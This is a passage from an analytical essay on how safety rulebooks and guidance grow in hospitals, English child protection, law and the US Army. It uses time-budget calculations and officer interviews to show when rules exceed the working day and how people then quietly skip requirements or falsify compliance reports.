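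Kellogg and colleagues counted 76 proposals to reinforce a hospital policy and only 44 to change one. Reinforcing a policy takes up meeting time but doesn't lengthen the rulebook. There were 170 changes to policies, processes and forms in eight years, or about 21 a year. Some of these will have replaced an older instruction, so the net growth from this source was probably smaller. The rulebook could still have grown faster overall, because the count covers only incidents that New York State required the hospital to report and investigate.

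Larger studies rate proposed changes on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. A "strong" change, such as equipment that makes the error physically impossible, depends little on people altering their behaviour, while a "weak" one, such as training, depends on it almost entirely. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, applied this scale to every root cause analysis of the most serious events in public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. They found no strong recommendation in 72 per cent of the investigations.

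Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, pooled 11 studies from five countries and Hong Kong, and could classify the recommendations in ten of them. The pool includes the American hospital and the Victorian investigations, so it does not independently confirm either. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, provide newer evidence from a random sample of 300 investigations in three Australian states in 2022 and 2023.

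| Study | Investigations | Proposals | Training | Policies and procedures | Strong changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellogg and colleagues | 302, of which 106 led to proposals | 499 | 20% | 8.8% changed a policy, 15.2% reinforced one | Not rated; 4.8% changed the physical environment and 4.6% the IT |
| Hibbert and colleagues | 227 | 1,137 | One of the two most frequent types | The other most frequent type | 8% |
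| Lea and colleagues | 2,796 | 4,579 | 27.5% | 14.8% new, 6.7% adjusted | 4.9% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 300 | 1,006 | 16% | 18% reviewed or enhanced a policy | 6% |

In the last row, the percentages are shares of 1,314 classifications, because some recommendations fitted more than one type.

In all the studies, hospitals usually responded to an incident with training or paperwork and seldom with redesign. The evidence that incidents produce *new* rules is weaker. In the pooled data, about one recommendation in seven was for a new procedure, memorandum or policy, and nearly as many were too vague to classify.

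Of the 4,579 pooled recommendations, 676 called for a new procedure, memorandum or policy, about 48 times as many as the 14 that called for a simpler process. Another 17 called for more staff or less work. The classification has no category for abolishing a rule. A few abolitions may be counted among the adjusted policies, but if investigators had proposed them often, the researchers would presumably have needed a category for them. Lea and colleagues also report that the studies gave little consideration to harm that the recommendations themselves might do.

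Redesigning a system can add to staff's work, even when safety researchers rate the change as strong. Bowditch and colleagues' example of a strong recommendation is to alter an electronic record so that only a doctor of registrar rank or above can authorise changes to the criteria for calling an emergency team. The software enforces the rule, so nobody can forget it, but the registrar has one more thing to approve.

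The ratings also don't show which changes work. Lea and colleagues note that hospitals borrowed such scales largely from other industries, with minimal evidence from health care. In one of the pooled studies, local managers judged that 84 per cent of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better, though managers have an interest in saying so. Kellogg and colleagues used a more objective measure. Over the eight years, they counted 25 cases in which surgical teams had left an object inside a patient, and they suggest that the cases recurred because the solutions were poor. But the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so this is roughly one case in 11,000 operations, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether the reminders prevented any.

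All of these studies count proposals. They don't show how many a hospital adopted, or how many of the adopted rules were still in force ten years later. Finding that out requires following a rulebook through successive editions.

### The growth and cutting of England's child-protection guidance

*Working Together to Safeguard Children* is the British government's guidance on how social workers, police, doctors, teachers and others in England should cooperate to protect children. Mills (2013), a child protection blogger, reports that the first version appeared in the late 1980s and that every version until 2013 was longer than the one before, reaching 393 pages in 2010. According to *Professor Munro*, a Department for Education notice about a review of the system, the guidance had grown to 55 times its length in 1974, which would make the 1974 document about seven pages long. If Mills has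 the dates right, that document was a predecessor under another name.

Some of the growth followed the deaths of children. According to *Human rights have disappeared from 'Working Together'* (2013), a post on a British legal blog, the 2006 edition came after reforms that followed the death of Victoria Climbié. The 2010 edition included the recommendations of an inquiry held after the death of a boy known as Baby P. Both children died of abuse in the London borough of Haringey.

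In June 2010 the education secretary, Michael Gove, asked Eileen Munro of the London School of Economics to review child protection. *The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011) traces the system's reliance on procedure to four forces. People understandably react strongly when somebody kills or seriously harms a child. Many believe that better arrangements could remove uncertainty from the work. Public inquiries into a child's death tend to identify professional error without asking what caused it. Finally, managers gave too much weight to performance indicators, which drew attention to whether staff had completed a process rather than whether they had helped the child.

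Practitioners and managers told Munro that the growth of statutory guidance, targets and local rules had reduced their capacity to work directly with families. Community Care, a magazine for social workers, quoted her conclusion that the guidance had become "too long to be practically useful" and her warning that thick manuals can paralyse staff because they are hard to use. Her evidence on this point came from visits, consultations and about 550 survey responses. People fed up with paperwork are more likely to answer such a survey, so it shows that the complaint was common but not how common.

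Munro recommended radically reducing the guidance, keeping the rules that agencies need in order to work together and the principles of good practice, and leaving more of the rest to professional judgement. In June 2012 ministers published three short drafts which, according to the statement on Parallel Parliament (2012), would replace more than 700 pages of existing guidance. The final version came out in March 2013. A commenter in an online forum for early-years staff gave its length as 97 pages (*Revised safeguarding guidance for professionals*, 2013), which is a quarter of the length of the 2010 edition.

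Timpson (2013), the minister responsible, explained in *Working together to safeguard children* that social workers no longer had to carry out separate "initial" and "core" assessments of a child, or finish the initial one within ten working days. They still had to complete the whole assessment within 45 working days, a limit the government hoped to drop later if trials with eight local authorities went well. Timpson also announced a new national panel of experts to advise on reviews of serious cases, and local safeguarding boards would have to take its advice into account.

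The guidance has grown since. The 2018 edition has 116 pages, according to FE News' copy of the official listing, *Working together to safeguard children*, and a separate summary of the legal framework has 13. Leeds City Council counts seven updates after 2006, and the government has revised the guidance again since 2018 after consulting on *Working together to safeguard children*. The guidance grew by an average of nearly 11 pages a year between 1974 and 2010, but by only about four a year between 2013 and 2018. At that rate it would have taken until about 2090 to regain its former length. The cut had therefore lasted at least five years, although two editions are too few to establish a trend.

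### Counts of national law

Counts of national legislation are larger and harder to interpret. Amalberti reports that French legislation grew from 1,300 pages in 1990 to 2,500 in 2006. Dekker (2014), in *Employees*, an article for safety professionals, cites a count by Townsend (2013) in which the number of safety statutes doubled between 1974 and 2008 and the number of regulations interpreting and applying them rose a hundredfold.

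Townsend's second figure needs caution, because a hundredfold increase is possible only from a very small starting number. His count concerns Britain, where the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set out broad law and left the detail to later regulations. If he counted only regulations made under that Act, the total would have started near zero, and most of the increase would reflect a new system being built. The new regulations also often replaced ones made under older laws. Dekker does not explain how Townsend counted, so the doubling of statutes is the safer figure.

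Converting the counts into average yearly growth makes them easier to compare.

| What grew | Period | Change | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| English child-protection guidance | 1974–2010 | 55 times longer | 12% |
| The same guidance after the cut | 2013–2018 | 97 to 116 pages | 3.6% |
| French legislation (Amalberti) | 1990–2006 | 1,300 to 2,500 pages | 4.2% |
| Safety statutes (Townsend, in Dekker) | 1974–2008 | Doubled | 2.1% |
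| Safety regulations (Townsend, in Dekker) | 1974–2008 | 100 times as many | 14.5% |

The rates range from 2 to 14.5 per cent, so they do not support any general law of growth. The sample is also likely to lean towards growth, because people who write about excessive rules have little reason to publish a count that stayed level.

### Do rules breed more rules?

An average growth rate does not show whether rule-making is speeding up or slowing down. According to one old idea about bureaucracy, rule-making speeds up because each rule creates exceptions, disputes and supervisory duties that require further rules. The alternative is that it slows down, because organisations write rules to deal with recurring problems, and as rules cover more of these problems, fewer remain that need a new one.

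Martin Schulz tested these ideas in *Limits to Bureaucratic Growth* (1998), using the rules of an American research university. He found that the more rules the university already had, the more slowly it created new ones, which contradicts the idea that rules breed rules. James March, Schulz and Xueguang Zhou extended the work in *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), which follows Stanford University's written rules over much of its history and studies how they were created, revised and abolished.

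Schulz's result is the best evidence against a runaway rulebook, but a rulebook can keep growing while rule-making slows. Suppose a company with *N* rules adds 30 − *N*/20 new ones a year. With 100 rules it adds 25 a year, and with 400 it adds 10. If it never removes any, the total levels off near 600. If its staff can follow only 300, the rulebook becomes too long for them before it stops growing. Removing five rules a year would lower the ceiling to 500, which is still too many. The result is therefore evidence that procedural inflation has a limit, but not that the limit is a manageable number of rules.

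A count of new rules, like a count of procedures, can also miss growth inside existing ones. *Working Together* would count as a single document even as it grew to 393 pages.

Universities also differ from the industries that worry safety researchers, because a dispute over examination grades doesn't usually lead to a public inquiry. A university can therefore more easily decide that its existing rule is good enough. After a fatal accident, an organisation may feel that it has to add a rule even if one already covers the case. The hospital that re-emphasised its sponge policy didn't add one, at least on paper. Amalberti's figure of more than 200 new European aviation documents a year is a single yearly rate, so it can't show whether rule-making there was slowing.

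### Why removing a rule is harder than adding one

Rae and colleagues, who introduced the idea of safety clutter in 2018, described two imbalances that would make rulebooks grow (summarised in Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, *Safety clutter*, 2026). The first is that adding a safety task is easier than removing one. The second is that incidents and outside pressure often prompt organisations to add safety work, but organisations rarely have an occasion to assess the old work and drop what is unnecessary.

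Rae and colleagues also identified three ways clutter builds up. Organisations add a task that serves the same purpose as an existing one, apply a rule to people it was never meant for, or specify a simple precaution in so much detail that it becomes a bureaucratic burden. Dekker quotes an Australian wildlife surveyor whose case fits the second. The surveyor has to wear a hard hat even in fields without trees, along with steel-capped boots, safety glasses and long sleeves buttoned at the wrist. Dekker points out that in a hot climate the extra clothing may itself cause heat stroke.

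Raheemy and colleagues looked for these patterns in North American construction by holding three focus groups with 29 experienced safety practitioners and observing work on 11 building sites for about 200 hours. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety reports in *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* that corrective actions after serious events often led to blanket requirements that applied far beyond the original circumstances. One superintendent complained, "They just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not". A safety coordinator described a generic, outdated policy that was still in place although it no longer matched the work.

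The study's most useful result for anyone shortening a rulebook is its distinction between pure and conditional clutter. Pure clutter, such as a habit that has outlived its reason, has little value however an organisation carries it out. Conditional clutter is waste inside an otherwise useful activity. A briefing before a job may be worth holding, but a crew that hears the same hazard information at three meetings in one day is wasting time at two of them. Three of the study's four families of clutter are conditional, and deleting the whole rule in those cases would also remove the useful part. A rule requiring a briefing before every job takes a few minutes to write, but finding out which of three briefings a crew can do without means watching the crew and talking to whoever asked for each one.

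Rules can also pile up without an accident. For *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people from contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies in Australian construction. An employers' representative said that safe work method statements, which set out how to do a dangerous job, had grown to between 60 and 90 pages and that nobody read them. Companies responded by introducing a short card for workers to fill in before starting, but they kept the long statements too.

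Outsiders can also block the removal of a rule. One contractor told Lim and colleagues that four or five external auditors review its system every year and that each has a different view of what should be in it. If a client, an insurer and an auditor all ask for the same weekly inspection form, the contractor can drop it only when all three agree, even though any one of them could have introduced it. Sometimes a form survives even though nobody objects to removing it. Another contractor described a company that tracked its vehicles in real time and still required the paper journey form that the tracking had made redundant.

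These explanations are plausible and fit Amalberti's point about blame, but they rest on accounts from practitioners who had agreed to talk about clutter. Neither construction study tested them directly by counting how many rules a company added and removed over time. AIHS adds that Raheemy and colleagues did not establish a causal link between clutter and serious injuries. Lim and colleagues warn that the effects of removing supposed clutter remain untested, and that a company could remove something that protects people. A manager therefore has some reason to hesitate before deleting an old rule.

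England's government managed to shorten its child-protection guidance, but it needed an outside review, a sympathetic minister and a consultation of almost three months, and the shorter edition came into force nearly three years after the review began. The preceding addition was also slow, since the 2010 edition drew on a progress report that Leeds City Council dates to 2008. The cut in pages doesn't show how much guidance people could now ignore. In *Guidance streamlined to safeguard children*, an article on the shorter edition in the trade magazine CYP Now, one speaker accepted that cutting was part of the solution and spoke of guides on separate topics for people to consult as needed. Such guides can be sensible, but they move guidance elsewhere without abolishing it.

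### What a page count leaves out

A page count doesn't measure the burden on one worker. *Working Together* addresses chief executives, social workers, police officers, health staff, teachers and volunteers, and none has to act on every page. A teacher might have needed ten of its 393 pages and a social worker a hundred. Page counts of French legislation have the same problem, because few of the pages apply to any one employer.

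A single line can also create more work than a chapter. The requirement to complete an initial assessment within ten working days takes up little space in print, but it set the pace of work for every social worker who assessed children. Removing it may have relieved them more than cutting a hundred pages of advice. Conversely, a government could halve its guidance by deleting explanations while leaving every duty in place. To estimate the burden, one would have to list the duties that apply to a particular job and measure how long they take.

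Page counts also can't show whether new hazards or new knowledge justified the added rules. Guidance written in 1974 could not have covered online abuse. Some of the growth Dekker cites may have contributed to the reduction in harm that he credits to bureaucracy. A fair test would be to sample the added rules and check what danger each one addressed, how common that danger was, and whether an earlier rule already covered it.

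Finally, a rulebook's length doesn't show why it grew. In an academic paper, Dugmore reads Munro as blaming successive changes after children's deaths for overburdening social workers with regulation, and the timing of the 2006 and 2010 editions fits that explanation. But Munro also blamed performance targets, which can be introduced without a death, and Leeds City Council describes the 2015 update as focused on helping children early, as their needs emerge. Commercial pressure can also make rulebooks grow. Dekker cites figures showing that, in 116 countries, the number of companies with a certified safety management system rose from 26,222 in 2006 to 56,251 in 2009. He writes that businesses increasingly require proof of such systems from one another.

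The hospital studies follow incidents only as far as the proposed rules, and the page counts seldom record where each rule came from. Connecting the two would require a register of when and why each rule was added and, if it ended, when it was removed. With such a register, a researcher could find out how many of the 44 policy changes that the American hospital proposed between 2001 and 2008 were adopted, how many replaced an older rule, and how many are still in force.

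## Time calculations: when the rules do not fit the working day

Even a complete register of rules would not show whether staff can follow them all. That depends on the time budget.

### The time budget

Suppose that rule *i* takes *tᵢ* minutes each time it applies, that it applies *fᵢ* times in a period, and that the worker has *T* minutes in that period. She can obey every rule only if

*f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + … + fₙtₙ ≤ T*

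The total has to include time for the work itself as well as for the safety rules. The warehouse driver's strap checks take 90 × 1.5 = 135 minutes, and her photograph log takes 90 × 2 = 180. The log raised her total from 330 minutes to 510, which is longer than her 480-minute shift. The same calculation applies to a person who must approve an AI system's outputs, where *f* is the number of outputs and *t* is the time needed to review each one properly.

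When the sum is larger than *T*, *T* divided by the sum is the largest share of the required time that anyone can put in. For the driver, this is 480/510, or 94 per cent. The share measures minutes rather than rules, so someone who skips one long task may still follow nearly every rule.

Workers may be unable to follow all the rules even if their duties fit within the shift, because they also need time for each duty when it falls due. A driver with 475 minutes of duties in a 480-minute shift will fall behind the first time a lorry arrives late.

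### The US Army's 297 days

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns American company commanders, usually captains, who lead units of roughly a hundred soldiers. The Army's chief of staff wanted a list of all the training that higher headquarters ordered them to carry out, and recommendations for removing or modifying half of the training not directly related to a unit's combat mission. *Stifled Innovation?* (Wong, 2002) reports the findings of a task force at the Army War College.

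The researchers searched the regulations, policy letters and training guidance of every level from brigade up to the Department of the Army, and visited four major commands, three corps and eight divisions. They found more than 100 separate requirements. A panel of former battalion commanders helped estimate how long each one took, assuming a ten-hour duty day. A class on the benefits of an honourable discharge, for example, took about an hour a year. Together the requirements took 297 days a year, but weekends, holidays and other days off left only 256 days for training. A company therefore had time for at most 86 per cent of what its superiors had ordered.

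Mission training such as marksmanship and maintenance took 254 of the 297 days, and other training, such as equal opportunity classes, took 43. Complaints about mandatory training tended to focus on these other classes, but halving them would have freed only about 21 days of the 41-day excess. Abolishing them all would have left the commander two spare days in the year. Wong reports that many of the commanders he interviewed thought the classes valuable and hesitated to cut them.

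The gap is large but open to dispute. Wong calls his 256 days extremely conservative, and an Army training circular sets a goal of 242, which would lower the ceiling to 81 per cent. But the gap disappears if the panel overestimated the average length of a requirement by 16 per cent. Wong doesn't describe any allowance for training that meets two requirements at once, such as maintenance practice during a field exercise.

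An inspection ten years later provided evidence that did not depend on estimated durations. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) quotes the Army Inspector General's 2012 report on units going through Army Force Generation, the cycle that prepared them for deployment. The inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks. The finding does not show how much the companies left undone, since one missed class would be enough to fail, but it makes it unlikely that the 297 days were only a result of the panel's guesses.

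Late notice made things worse. At two American posts, Wong found that more than 80 per cent of outside requests for soldiers' help arrived over two months before the event. Yet 76 per cent of those reached the company within six weeks of the event, when its training schedule was already supposed to be fixed.

Wong compares an infantry commander's calendar from 1978 with another's from 2001 and finds that the later one left far less time for training the commander had planned himself. Two calendars are thin evidence of a trend, although he considers them representative. He attributes the change to large exercises at new training centres, to lessons from peacekeeping deployments that became checklists for the next units, and to a general wish to minimise risk. The Army's requirements could therefore grow to exceed the time available in a year even if fatal accidents did not prompt every addition.

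### How one more rule can lower safety

Once rules fill the available time, following a new one leaves less time for an old one. Suppose one strap check in 10,000 prevents a load from falling, and the photograph log, which helps managers spot suppliers who pack badly, prevents one fall for every 50,000 photographs. The driver takes 22,500 photographs over her 250 shifts a year, which prevents 0.45 falls, so the log is a good rule when considered alone.

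But she is 30 minutes short on every shift. If she finds the time by skipping 20 strap checks a day, she skips 5,000 a year, which leads to 0.5 extra falls and makes the warehouse slightly more dangerous than it would be without the log. If she skips 15 photographs a day instead, the log still prevents about 0.38 falls a year. She may well drop the strap checks, because the log reveals missing photographs but not missing checks.

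Her 150 spare minutes covered most of the time the log took, so the next rule would have to replace other work. It would improve safety only if it prevented more harm than the work it replaced, so the useful comparison is harm prevented per minute. A minute of strap checking prevents almost seven times as many falls as a minute of photography.

The warehouse could bring the total back under 480 minutes by cutting her quota from 90 pallets to 84. The log would then reduce her output by six pallets a shift, a loss that managers don't see when they add the log and leave the quota alone.

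### The primary-care doctor's 27-hour day

The most detailed calculations are for American primary-care doctors. In *Family Physicians as Team Leaders*, Yarnall, Østbye and colleagues (2009) combined two of their earlier estimates. In 2003 they had calculated that a doctor with 2,500 patients would need 7.4 hours a day to provide every preventive service recommended by the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that grades the evidence for screening, counselling and similar care. In 2005 they had estimated that caring for ten common chronic diseases would take 10.6 hours a day, allowing ten minutes for each visit that the guidelines recommended. With the 3.7 hours that doctors already spent on acute problems, the total came to 21.7 hours a day.

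Porter, Boyd and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care*, repeated the exercise with the 2020 recommendations. They drew 1,000 imaginary lists of 2,500 patients from a national health survey of 5,856 adults, worked out which services each patient was eligible for, and multiplied by the time each service takes. For example, American adults make about 637 acute care visits a year per 1,000 people, so 2,500 patients make about 1,590. At 21 minutes each, these visits take 557 hours a year, or 2.2 hours a day over about 250 working days.

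| Hours a day for 2,500 patients | Yarnall and colleagues, doctor alone | Porter and colleagues, doctor alone | Porter and colleagues, doctor's share in a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 7.4 | 14.1 | 2.0 |
| Ten chronic diseases | 10.6 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Acute problems | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Records and messages | Not counted | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Total | 21.7 | 26.7 | 9.3 |

The rise from 21.7 to 26.7 hours should not be read as procedural inflation. More than half of it comes from records and messages, which the earlier total left out. Chronic care took less time because newer guidelines recommended fewer visits. Prevention time nearly doubled, but Porter and colleagues attribute most of that to more realistic times for counselling. They cite a calculation by Privett and Guerrier that put prevention under the same 2020 recommendations at 8.6 hours a day, five and a half hours less than their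 own figure.

The time is also unevenly spread. Of the 48 preventive tasks that Porter and colleagues list, four kinds of counselling (on weight, diet and exercise, alcohol, and blood sugar) take up more than two-thirds of the 14.1 hours. Weight-loss counselling alone takes 4.1 hours, about half a working day, because the trials that showed a benefit used a dozen or more sessions a year. The 14 shortest tasks, almost a third of the list, together take less than nine minutes a day, so deleting all of them would save the doctor far less time than deleting weight-loss counselling.

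### How the answer changes with the assumptions

Porter and colleagues assume that every eligible patient accepts every service, but many would not attend a dozen sessions on their weight. Even if patients took up only half of the preventive and chronic care, a doctor working alone would need about 16 hours a day to follow the guidelines.

A doctor who sees a patient about diabetes can check blood pressure at the same visit, so Porter and colleagues tried shorter times for patients with related diseases. This saved only 1.2 hours a day. Allowing five minutes instead of ten for each chronic-disease visit saved 3.6 hours. They rate the evidence behind all ten of their chronic-disease times as weak, but even without any chronic-disease care, the total would still be 19.5 hours a day.

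Sharing the work has a much larger effect. When dietitians, counsellors and nurses take over everything their qualifications allow, the doctor's day falls to 9.3 hours. Porter and colleagues write that the work fits an eight-hour day only under their best-case assumptions, which give 4.5 hours, but their own results imply that a doctor in such a team with 2,000 patients instead of 2,500 would need about 7.4 hours.

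The team would still have to do the work, though, and each doctor would need a dietitian for 7.2 hours a day and a counsellor for 3.6. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, pays for a dietitian's advice only if the patient has diabetes or kidney disease or has had a kidney transplant, although the Task Force recommends dietary counselling for other groups too. Giving each doctor fewer patients would require more doctors, and primary care is already short of them.

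The time available is also uncertain. Yarnall and colleagues use a survey in which family doctors spent 40.2 hours a week on direct patient care, while *Assessment of Physician Priorities in Delivery of Preventive Care* cites a figure of 27 per cent of the day, or little more than two hours out of eight. The two figures probably rest on different definitions of direct care, but if the lower figure is right, even the team's 2.0 hours of prevention would leave the doctor almost no time with sick patients.

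*Estimated time spent on preventive services by primary care physicians* (Pollak, Krause and colleagues, 2008) partly checks the times used in the 2003 calculation. It uses records of about 11,500 visits to estimate how much longer a visit lasted when the doctor provided a given service. The 2003 calculation allowed one minute for cholesterol, but check-ups that covered cholesterol were 5.4 minutes longer. The calculation also allowed three minutes for advice on giving up smoking, but check-ups that included such advice were hardly longer.

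The smoking result could mean that doctors kept the advice very short, or that they gave it properly and cut something else to stay within the appointment. Comparing visit lengths cannot show which happened. Pollak and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors who recorded counselling more smokers also recorded less cancer screening. This would be expected if counselling displaced screening, but some other difference between the doctors or their patients could also explain it.

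The method sometimes produces a workload that fits the working day. *Cost of “Ideal Minimum Integrated Care” for Type 2 Diabetes and Hypertension* calculates the staff time for a basic package of care in a Cambodian population of 10,000, assuming only half the people use the health centre. The package needs 87 days a year from a doctor, 75 from a nurse and 81 from a community health worker, so one of each is enough. But it covers two diseases and uses about a third of the doctor's year, so three more packages of the same size would not fit.

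### What counts as mandatory

The Army's requirements were orders, but a doctor who never offers a dozen weight-loss sessions breaks no law. The medical calculations therefore show only that doctors cannot meet a recommended standard of care, not that they must break rules.

Guidelines can become more like rules when managers treat advice as an obligation. *Guidelines and clinicians' time needed to treat* (Marlowe, 2023), a London general practitioner's letter to the *BMJ*, calls for an end to using guidelines to manage doctors' performance. If a clinic loses money or a doctor gets a poor appraisal for each service left out, the time calculation describes something close to a rulebook. Otherwise, most of the recommendations are options from which a competent doctor chooses for each patient.

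Even within the Army, mandatory training depends on where a soldier serves. In an article for War Room, the Army War College's online journal, Mike Ferguson, then a first lieutenant, lists 20 common mandatory courses, on subjects such as cyber awareness, traffic safety and human trafficking. About ten came from Army headquarters and the rest from lower commands. Two companies with the same mission could therefore have quite different totals, and headquarters could not work out either total from its own orders alone.

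### Contradictions and memory

Adding up the minutes that rules take would not reveal the conflict between the laboratory's two rules about its door. Milder conflicts do add minutes to the total. When Pollak and colleagues wrote, the Task Force considered the evidence insufficient to recommend the PSA blood test for prostate cancer to men under 75. The American Cancer Society said that doctors should explain the test to men from the age of 50, and that not offering it was inappropriate. A doctor could satisfy both bodies by explaining the test and the uncertainty about it. Check-ups in which doctors dealt with the test were about five minutes longer, and Pollak and colleagues suggest that this complexity was one reason.

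The calculation also assumes that people remember each rule when it applies. If a doctor with 2,500 patients checks 48 recommendations once a year for each patient, at five seconds apiece, the checking takes four minutes per patient, or 40 minutes a day, before she acts on any of them. Software can do much of this checking, but then she has to read the reminders. Without these checks, she may have time for a service and still miss it, as the electrician missed his gas test.

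*Is 'too much medicine' a guideline‐driven phenomenon?*, a paper from a guideline developers' working group on patients with several diseases, argues that these patients need time to decide with their doctor which problems matter most, and that working through the recommendations one by one is the wrong use of a consultation. Their care could take less time in total than the calculations suggest, because some treatments would be dropped, but deciding which ones would take time that no guideline counts.

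### Publishing the time each guideline needs

*Guidelines should consider clinicians' time needed to treat* (Johansson, Guyatt and Montori, 2023) proposes that medical guideline writers should estimate how much staff time their advice will take. As Johansson explained to the Swedish university newsletter Akademiliv (2023), the method multiplies the time an intervention takes by the number of patients who qualify, then divides by the working time of the staff who would provide it. The result is one term of the time-budget sum as a share of *T*. With Porter and colleagues' figures, weight-loss counselling takes 4.1 hours of an eight-hour day, or 51 per cent. Johansson said that she and her colleagues had deliberately kept the method simple so that people would use it.

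The medical news site MDedge describes the measure differently, as the clinician time needed to improve the outcome for one person. Suppose that one kind of advice takes 20 minutes and helps one patient in 50, while a quick test takes five minutes and helps one in 300. The advice takes about 17 hours for each person it helps and the test takes 25, so the test is the one to drop, even though it takes less time per patient. A clinic needs to know the share of working time to tell whether it is overloaded, and the hours per person helped to decide what to give up.

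Neither number solves the problem if each panel looks only at its own guideline. If forty panels each asked for 4 per cent of a doctor's time, together they would ask for 160 per cent. Somebody would have to keep track of the total and have the authority to refuse further guidelines. *Prioritizing Patients With the Greatest Care Needs* (Niklasson, Montori and Johansson) proposes that family doctors take the lead in deciding how they spend their time. They know best how much they are being asked to do, but a doctor who leaves out a recommended service may have to defend that choice alone if a patient comes to harm.

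Panels would also be estimating how much time their own advice takes. A panel that believes in its recommendation has some reason to assume a short consultation, and even honest assumptions can produce very different figures, as the two estimates for the 2020 preventive services show. Timing the work in clinics that provide the service would give a fairer figure, but few panels could do that before they publish.

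## Surveys, interviews and observation: which rules people skip

A time calculation can show that some duties must go undone, but researchers have to ask people or watch them work to learn which duties they drop and whether they admit it. People who quietly skip rules have reason to hide it from researchers too, so an admission that could damage the speaker's career is stronger evidence than a general complaint about red tape.

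### What army officers admitted

The US Army required 297 days of training in a year that had room for 256, and officers still had to report on all of it. To find out what went into those reports, Wong and Gerras, both retired officers working at the Army War College, held discussions with scores of officers and a few civilians. The participants included captains at two army posts, majors at Fort Leavenworth, Pentagon staff, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

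The discussions tended to begin with denials. One captain insisted that he had never given a false report. After about twenty minutes officers would start to mention "fudging" or "checking the box", and then they spoke more freely. A captain said his unit had many 15-minute online courses to complete and too few computers, so each nine-man squad picked its smartest member to take the course nine times and get everyone a certificate. Another unit met its quarterly requirement for training on sexual assault by gathering the platoons around a radio and telling them not to touch girls.

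Having one soldier take a 15-minute course nine times saved the squad less time than it might seem. It takes 135 minutes unless he speeds up, the same total as nine soldiers taking the course once each. But it did spare the squad from getting nine men to a computer in a busy week. A time budget that counts only the length of each course leaves out that effort.

Officers were selective about what they skipped. One said that people requested casualty evacuations and reported enemy contact promptly and accurately because they knew what the reports were for. Another took care over figures his commander would use, but was content for figures going to a staff office to be "probably a little off".

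The storyboard, a set of slides describing each incident, annoyed officers in Iraq and Afghanistan more than any other requirement. One captain said he had already reported the incident by voice and in writing, and sometimes had four hours before the next mission, so he planned the mission and copied old slides. This did little harm, but a senior officer said that some people stopped reporting contact with the enemy at all, because a report would require a storyboard. The added rule led those people to break an older, more important one. The photograph log might likewise lead the warehouse driver to skip strap checks.

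Officers also differed in these private choices. Some thought it harmless to leave an accidental weapon discharge out of a report if nobody was hurt, while others, especially in the combat arms, considered the discharge a serious breach that a leader had to report. Officers could not settle the matter openly without admitting that they left things out.

### Why they did not report the gap

Wong and Gerras found that officers who could not do everything seldom had a practical way to say so. One officer described a company commander who truthfully reports that 85 per cent of his soldiers have taken a class on human trafficking. Every other commander has reported 100, so he looks like the only one who failed. The army was also shrinking at the time, and officers were competing for fewer places. If everyone had reported 85 per cent, the figure would have looked normal, but no single commander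 could bring that about.

The people who received the reports knew that some were inaccurate. A staff officer at the Pentagon, asked whether units sent in inaccurate data, replied, "Sure, I used to do it when I was down there." One colonel recalled that his brigade's situation report was due on Friday, the battalions' on Thursday and the companies' on Wednesday, so the companies described events that had not yet happened. Wong and Gerras call the arrangement "mutually agreed deception". In this case headquarters knew of the problem in general, but because units did not report which requirements they had dropped, it could not tell whether those were trivial or vital.

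Wong and Gerras attribute the officers' easy consciences to what behavioural ethics calls ethical fading, in which a person stops seeing a decision as a moral one. Euphemisms, distance and repetition all contribute. Ticking a box is easier than lying to a superior's face, and an officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for a counselling session that never took place, but not after years of doing so. Army rules require a superior to counsel each officer within 30 days of the start of a rating period and every quarter after that, and three people confirm on a form that it happened. According to Wong and Gerras, the quarterly sessions are extremely rare, and nobody minds invented dates as long as they do not fall on a weekend.

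Officers' most common excuse was that the requirement was "dumb". They also said they were protecting their soldiers or the mission. One captain falsified how far a lieutenant had stood from a bomb blast, because an accurate report of the possible brain injury might have forced the lieutenant's evacuation during a handover between units. He believed his men would die without a leader. He may have been right, but the lieutenant missed the check the rule was meant to ensure.

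Wong and Gerras do not say how many officers admitted to false reports, and they pressed those who denied it, which may have led some to agree with what their interviewers expected. But officers gain nothing by confessing to dishonesty, and people who sent reports and people who received them gave the same account. The discussions are good evidence that false compliance reports were familiar at several ranks and posts, but not of how common they were.

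The most direct testimony that the *number* of requirements matters came from an army officer, who said his unit could do two or three things in a day, but that if it got 20 it would do 15 of them badly and hope its superiors ignored the other five. Complaints about dumb requirements are different, since an officer might skip a pointless form even if it were the only one. An Army War College study found inaccurate reporting "rampant" in 1970, and one captain blamed impossible demands even then. Overload may therefore be an old problem in the army, in which case the false reports are not evidence that recent growth in the rules caused them.

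### The army after the study

The army's leaders were open to the findings. Thompson (2015) reported in *Time* that they were reviewing the burden of regulations, and that Army Secretary John McHugh thought it legitimate to ask whether soldiers had too much to do in too little time.

Four years later the complaints had hardly changed. *Reducing the Time Burdens of Army Company Leaders* (Saum-Manning, Krueger and colleagues, 2019), a study by the research organisation RAND, examined the work of company commanders, executive officers and first sergeants. They worked 12.5 hours a day on average, longer than 96 per cent of American workers, according to Army Times' *Army company leader workload is unsustainable* (2019). They spent less than a third of that time directly on their unit's training or readiness.

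The long day is itself evidence about the fourth link, because it means that leaders worked late as well as skipping things. Stars and Stripes' *You're constantly playing whack-a-mole* reports RAND's estimate that their balance of work and home life would improve if they worked 12 fewer hours a week. That would cut a 62.5-hour week to 50.5 hours, or about ten hours a day over five days, which is the duty day that Wong's panel assumed in 2002. Leaders were therefore making up part of the shortfall in time by working evenings, so a calculation based on a ten-hour day will overstate how much they left undone.

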